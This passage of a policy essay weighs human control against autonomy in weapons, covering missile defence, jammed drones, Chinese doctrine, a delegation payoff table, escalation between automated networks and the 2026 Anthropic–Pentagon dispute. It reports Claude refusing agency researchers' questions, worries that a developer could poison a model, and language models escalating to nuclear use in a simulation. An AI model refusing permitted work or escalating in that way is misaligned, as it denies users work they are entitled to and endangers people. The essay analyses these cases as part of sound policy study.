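Their model sorts an AI agent's activity by how quickly it changes. Slow components include the commander's intent and the rules of engagement, while fast ones include reactions to local events. If A(f) is the strength of the activity at frequency f, and W(f) is the weight that the designers give it, the resulting behaviour is:

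S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

On the invented coast, the order to protect the port might change once a night, while the agent's choice of which track to film changes every few seconds. With a weight of 1 for slow components and 0.3 for fast ones, the agent would follow the order fully but redirect the camera drones less readily.

The filter may preserve slow errors and suppress fast corrections. If the classifier labels gulls as drones all night, the filter preserves that steady error. If a civil aircraft's identification signal suddenly appears beside a track, the filter might suppress it as a fast change. Annett and Giordano want the weights to respond to context, which could help, but the software must then recognise which changes matter. They also want person and machine to share authority by degrees. That can work for planning, but a battery either fires or doesn't. The essay reports no trials.

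Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* offers a way to combine control and command by treating control as a series of judgements by designers, commanders and operators. It argues that operators may have the least influence of the three. But it still gives them the job of ending an engagement that goes wrong, so they need a way to stop it regardless of what was decided earlier.

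### Full autonomy as a necessity

Several American officials expect human approval to disappear from some decisions. DiNapoli quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying in 2024 that he didn't think having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was "possible anymore." In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North America's air defences, told senators that forces should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, but he wanted people to keep making the decisions that raise ethical questions.

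SecurityWeek reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a hypothetical Chinese hypersonic missile that the United States has only 90 seconds to stop. He argues that an operator may not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that an automatic response in space carries little risk. He says the Pentagon is developing procedures that match the level of autonomy to the risk.

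Some suppliers go much further. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, quotes Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, who predicted that AI agents would win before a technologically weaker enemy understood what was happening. Scale AI had a Pentagon contract for AI-assisted planning, so it stood to gain from this view. Project Ploughshares replies that such a future is a choice, and that law and policy can still constrain it. Michael's claim is easier to defend than Wang's because it concerns a single task, and people can measure how much time that task allows.

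### Missile defence

Some defensive systems must fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Israel's Trophy system protects tanks by detecting incoming rockets and destroying them. A rocket fired from 200 metres away and travelling at 250 metres a second arrives in 0.8 seconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to an expected light, and much longer to judge what is coming.

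Michael's 90 seconds are less clear-cut. The coastal officer needed 37 seconds to notice a warning, understand the situation, decide and send an order. At that pace, an officer could handle one missile in 90 seconds if detection and tracking took less than 53 seconds. Ten missiles, at eight seconds per decision, would take 109 seconds (10 to notice, 15 to understand, 80 to decide and 4 to send the order), so the officer would have to approve the response to the whole salvo at once.

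Michael also told Pirate Wires, correctly, that it is impractical to put people in space to aim and shoot, but the officer could give approval from the ground, since a radio signal reaches a satellite in low orbit in a few thousandths of a second. His better point is that the officer may have nothing useful to add. If only software can tell a warhead from a decoy, approval takes time without correcting errors. The low risk in space also depends on what else is there, since a defence that mistook a civilian rocket launch for an attack could start a crisis.

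Fielded systems show that automatic defence can work within narrow limits and fail outside them. Ships' automatic guns and the Patriot batteries of 2003 both faced real time pressure, but removing human approval was much safer for the ships, because little else flies at a ship at a missile's speed and angle.

### Drones that lose contact

In Ukraine, operators fly small attack drones by watching live video. Jamming or terrain often cuts the video just before impact. A drone flying at 25 metres a second that loses contact 500 metres from its target has 20 seconds of flight left. A faster method of approval wouldn't help, because the operator can't send anything to the drone.

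Ukrainian developers have responded with software that stays locked on a target once the operator has chosen it. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. These figures are not from a controlled trial, but an increase from 15% to 75% would reduce the average number of drones needed per hit from almost seven to between one and two.

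This is good evidence that jamming makes some autonomy valuable, but it doesn't show that machines need to choose the targets. The operator still approves the attack while the link works, but loses the chance to cancel it in the last 20 seconds, for example if a civilian car stops beside the target.

The harder case is a drone that loses contact before anyone has chosen a target. If it returns home, the force usually misses the target and may lose the drone as well. Letting it search for a target on its own might save the attack, but nobody will have judged what it hits. That risk may be reasonable over open water where only warships are present, but it is harder to justify on a village street, where civilians may be present.

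Forces can also counter jamming without giving drones more autonomy, by protecting the link to the operator. Both sides in Ukraine widely use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly, so it won't suit every attack.

### Planned strikes on fixed sites

A building stays in place while staff check it. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 1,000 sites require about 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for 20 people. Planners can do most of this work before a war begins and repeat the last part of each check before launch.

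Delay on the first day, when a commander wants to hit many sites, can give the enemy time to move aircraft or disperse troops. But the staff can prepare for this by checking targets early, adding reviewers, or striking the sites with the most recent records first. The school site at Minab had changed years before the strike, so if the reports about old target data are right, any shortage of time to check it came from not checking earlier.

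A target list may include both a fixed site and a mobile missile launcher that may drive away within ten minutes. A force that applies the launcher's deadline to every target gives up its checks on the fixed site for no military benefit.

| Task | Time available | What approval takes | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a rocket fired at a tank | Under a second | More time than there is | Probably the crew |
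| Stop a missile near a port | About 30 seconds | About 37 seconds, at the coastal officer's pace | Perhaps many lives |
| Finish a drone attack after losing contact | About 20 seconds | No extra time if the operator has already chosen the target | Most of the hits |
| Let a drone find a new target after losing contact | Minutes | Impossible until contact returns | A missed target and perhaps a drone |
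| Strike a fixed site | Hours to years | Perhaps ten minutes per site | Usually little, except on the opening day |

There is therefore too little time for human approval in close defence, but enough in most planned strikes. For drones, losing the communications link is a bigger obstacle to approval than speed, but a person can often approve the attack before the link breaks.

### Does a rival that delegates more win?

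The American argument from rivalry is mainly about China. In a 2018 study for RAND, an American research institute, Jeffrey Engstrom examined Chinese military writings on "systems confrontation". These writings describe modern war as a contest between whole operational systems, each combining sensors, command posts, weapons and logistics. A force wins by paralysing the enemy's system, for example by cutting its flow of information, destroying its important nodes or disrupting its tempo.

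This concept gives Americans reason to worry about networks that need constant human approval, since China plans to attack the links that carry that approval. It also gives them reason to be cautious about autonomy, because an enemy that feeds false data into a network may do more damage if no person checks the results.

China's government expects AI to matter in war. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2017 the state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small drones as a swarm, and in 2020 it showed a truck that launched dozens of attack drones from tubes. China displayed larger uncrewed combat aircraft at its September 2025 parade. These events show that China can build uncrewed aircraft and launch or fly many small ones together, but not that the aircraft can choose the right targets while an enemy jams and deceives them.

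Chinese military writers disagree about how much to delegate to machines. In a 2017 study for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania describes one officer's prediction of a battlefield "singularity", after which human thought could no longer keep up with combat. Other writers she cites emphasise cooperation between people and machines. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 CSET study and found that Chinese defence experts saw serious obstacles at home, including problems with data, testing and communications. Both studies rely on open publications, so China's secret programmes may be more or less advanced than the studies suggest.

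China's support in 2018 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons offers little reassurance. Hepworth and colleagues call its criteria for such weapons technologically and logically implausible. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few commanders would want a weapon like that, so banning it would barely restrict China.

The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the armed forces may make Chinese leaders reluctant to delegate to machines. It could also have the opposite effect, if leaders trust software from headquarters more than they trust junior officers.

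Whether a country benefits from delegating decisions to machines depends on how often the machines are wrong. Suppose that if only one country delegates, it gains 3 points and its rival loses 3, but errors by its own machines take 1 point from its score.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| The country keeps approval | 0 | −3 |
| The country delegates | 2 | −1 |

The country does better by delegating, whether or not its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a reason for them to agree not to delegate, if each can check that the other keeps the agreement. But if the errors subtract 4 points, the bottom row becomes −1 and −4, and the country should keep human approval even if its rival doesn't. The argument from rivalry therefore depends on the unstated premise that the machines decide well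 enough.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also an issue in the 2026 dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive supported partially autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that present AI systems were not reliable enough for them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

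According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it would use AI lawfully but would not accept a company's limits beyond those in law. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military. The first point is reasonable in principle, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier's chief executive. But a supplier may know better than its customer where its product fails, and companies routinely refuse to sell products for unsafe uses.

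The two sides may have been closer on missile defence than their argument suggests. According to Michael's account in Pirate Wires, Anthropic was open to automation for defence in space. This is only one side's account, but it is consistent with Amodei's statement. If the account is accurate, the dispute was more about who decides when a system is ready for autonomy than about whether speed can ever justify it.

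After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Fortune reported that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran in March. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal court in California found one of two designations invalid and an unconstitutional punishment for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one. It interpreted the law behind that designation more broadly, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

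Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority was persuaded by Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and by Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malicious intent.

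The two rulings leave the Pentagon free to exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts, while the California court's injunction still blocks the other designation (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided yet.

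The courts have interpreted procurement law and the right to free speech, but they have not determined whether any AI system is reliable enough to select and attack targets on its own.

### When two fast networks meet

Speed can also harm both sides. Suppose two rival networks each respond to the other's drones within five seconds by sending twice as many. One drone strays across a border, and the other side sends two. An officer who needs 37 seconds to intervene will be too late to stop the seventh response, which has 128 drones (2⁷). Neither network has malfunctioned, and each has recorded that it was responding to an attack.

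There is no public record of two automated weapon networks doing this in a real conflict. The closest large example comes from financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall of about 9% in a leading American share index, much of it within minutes. An exchange's safety mechanism then paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

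The comparison supports building in pauses, but an exchange can stop every trader at once, and nobody can do that to two opposing armies. If only one side pauses, the other may use the time to attack.

Wargames provide more direct but weaker evidence. In a 2020 RAND game run by Wong and colleagues, both sides in a Pacific crisis had autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. One game can show how this might happen but not how likely it is. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in a simulation. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and no armed force has said it would give a language model such powers.

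An error would do the most harm in nuclear warning. Supporters of using AI there hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people must check the warning, which may use up the time gained. If AI saves three minutes and the check takes four, leaders have a minute less than before. They cannot skip the check, because real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false. A system that assesses its sensors once a minute makes 525,600 assessments a year, so even one false alarm per million assessments would mean about one every two years.

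In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The system had no means of judging whether the report was a false alarm, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles.

The human checkpoints that Annett and Giordano propose for escalation suit actions that can wait, such as a strike on the base from which drones came. When there is no time for approval, a safer rule is to let machines destroy only what is already attacking. Shooting down 128 drones may be expensive, but it is much less likely to trigger a response from the other side's network than an attack on that side's territory. A force can adopt this rule without its enemy's agreement.

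The rule still leaves some risk, because an interceptor may hit a crewed aircraft, and the other side's software may misclassify an interceptor as an attack. Rivals could reduce this risk further by agreeing on how their uncrewed aircraft behave near a border and by keeping a line open for reporting accidents. Project Ploughshares also calls for incident reporting and ways to verify commitments, but noted in 2025 that the United States and China had no binding agreement on military AI.

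### Where the positions agree, and what would move them

Supporters of control, command and full autonomy disagree less about missile defence than readers might expect from their slogans. Amoroso and colleagues build on a Red Cross standard that includes limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, duration and scale, along with supervision and a way to intervene. Supporters of human command also rely on limits, and Michael wants autonomy to depend on risk. All of them could accept letting a system shoot at incoming missiles in empty airspace for a short time, if people can switch the system off.

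Annett and Giordano agree with Amoroso and colleagues that approval at the last step is not enough. Annett and Giordano would put more human choices into the software beforehand, while Amoroso and colleagues would also slow the process so that people can judge its results. This difference matters most when a drone has lost contact and found no target, and when staff face a long list of recommended strikes.

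| Position | A finding that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Reviewers with enough time and information catch no more errors than preset limits and automatic checks do |
| Command through intent and limits | Machines often misread the commander's intent in unfamiliar situations, or exceed their limits after losing contact |
| Full autonomy as a necessity | Approval costs few successful engagements, or deception makes unsupervised machines fail far more often than supervised ones |

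A force could look for all of these in one experiment. It would run the same simulated raids in three versions, one where humans approve each engagement, one where they set limits in advance and can veto, and one where they have no role after launch. An opposing team would jam the links and send decoys, and the organisers would count missed attackers and wrongful engagements in each version. The Air Force's DASH experiments already compare crews with and without software, but their published results don't compare these three levels of human control.
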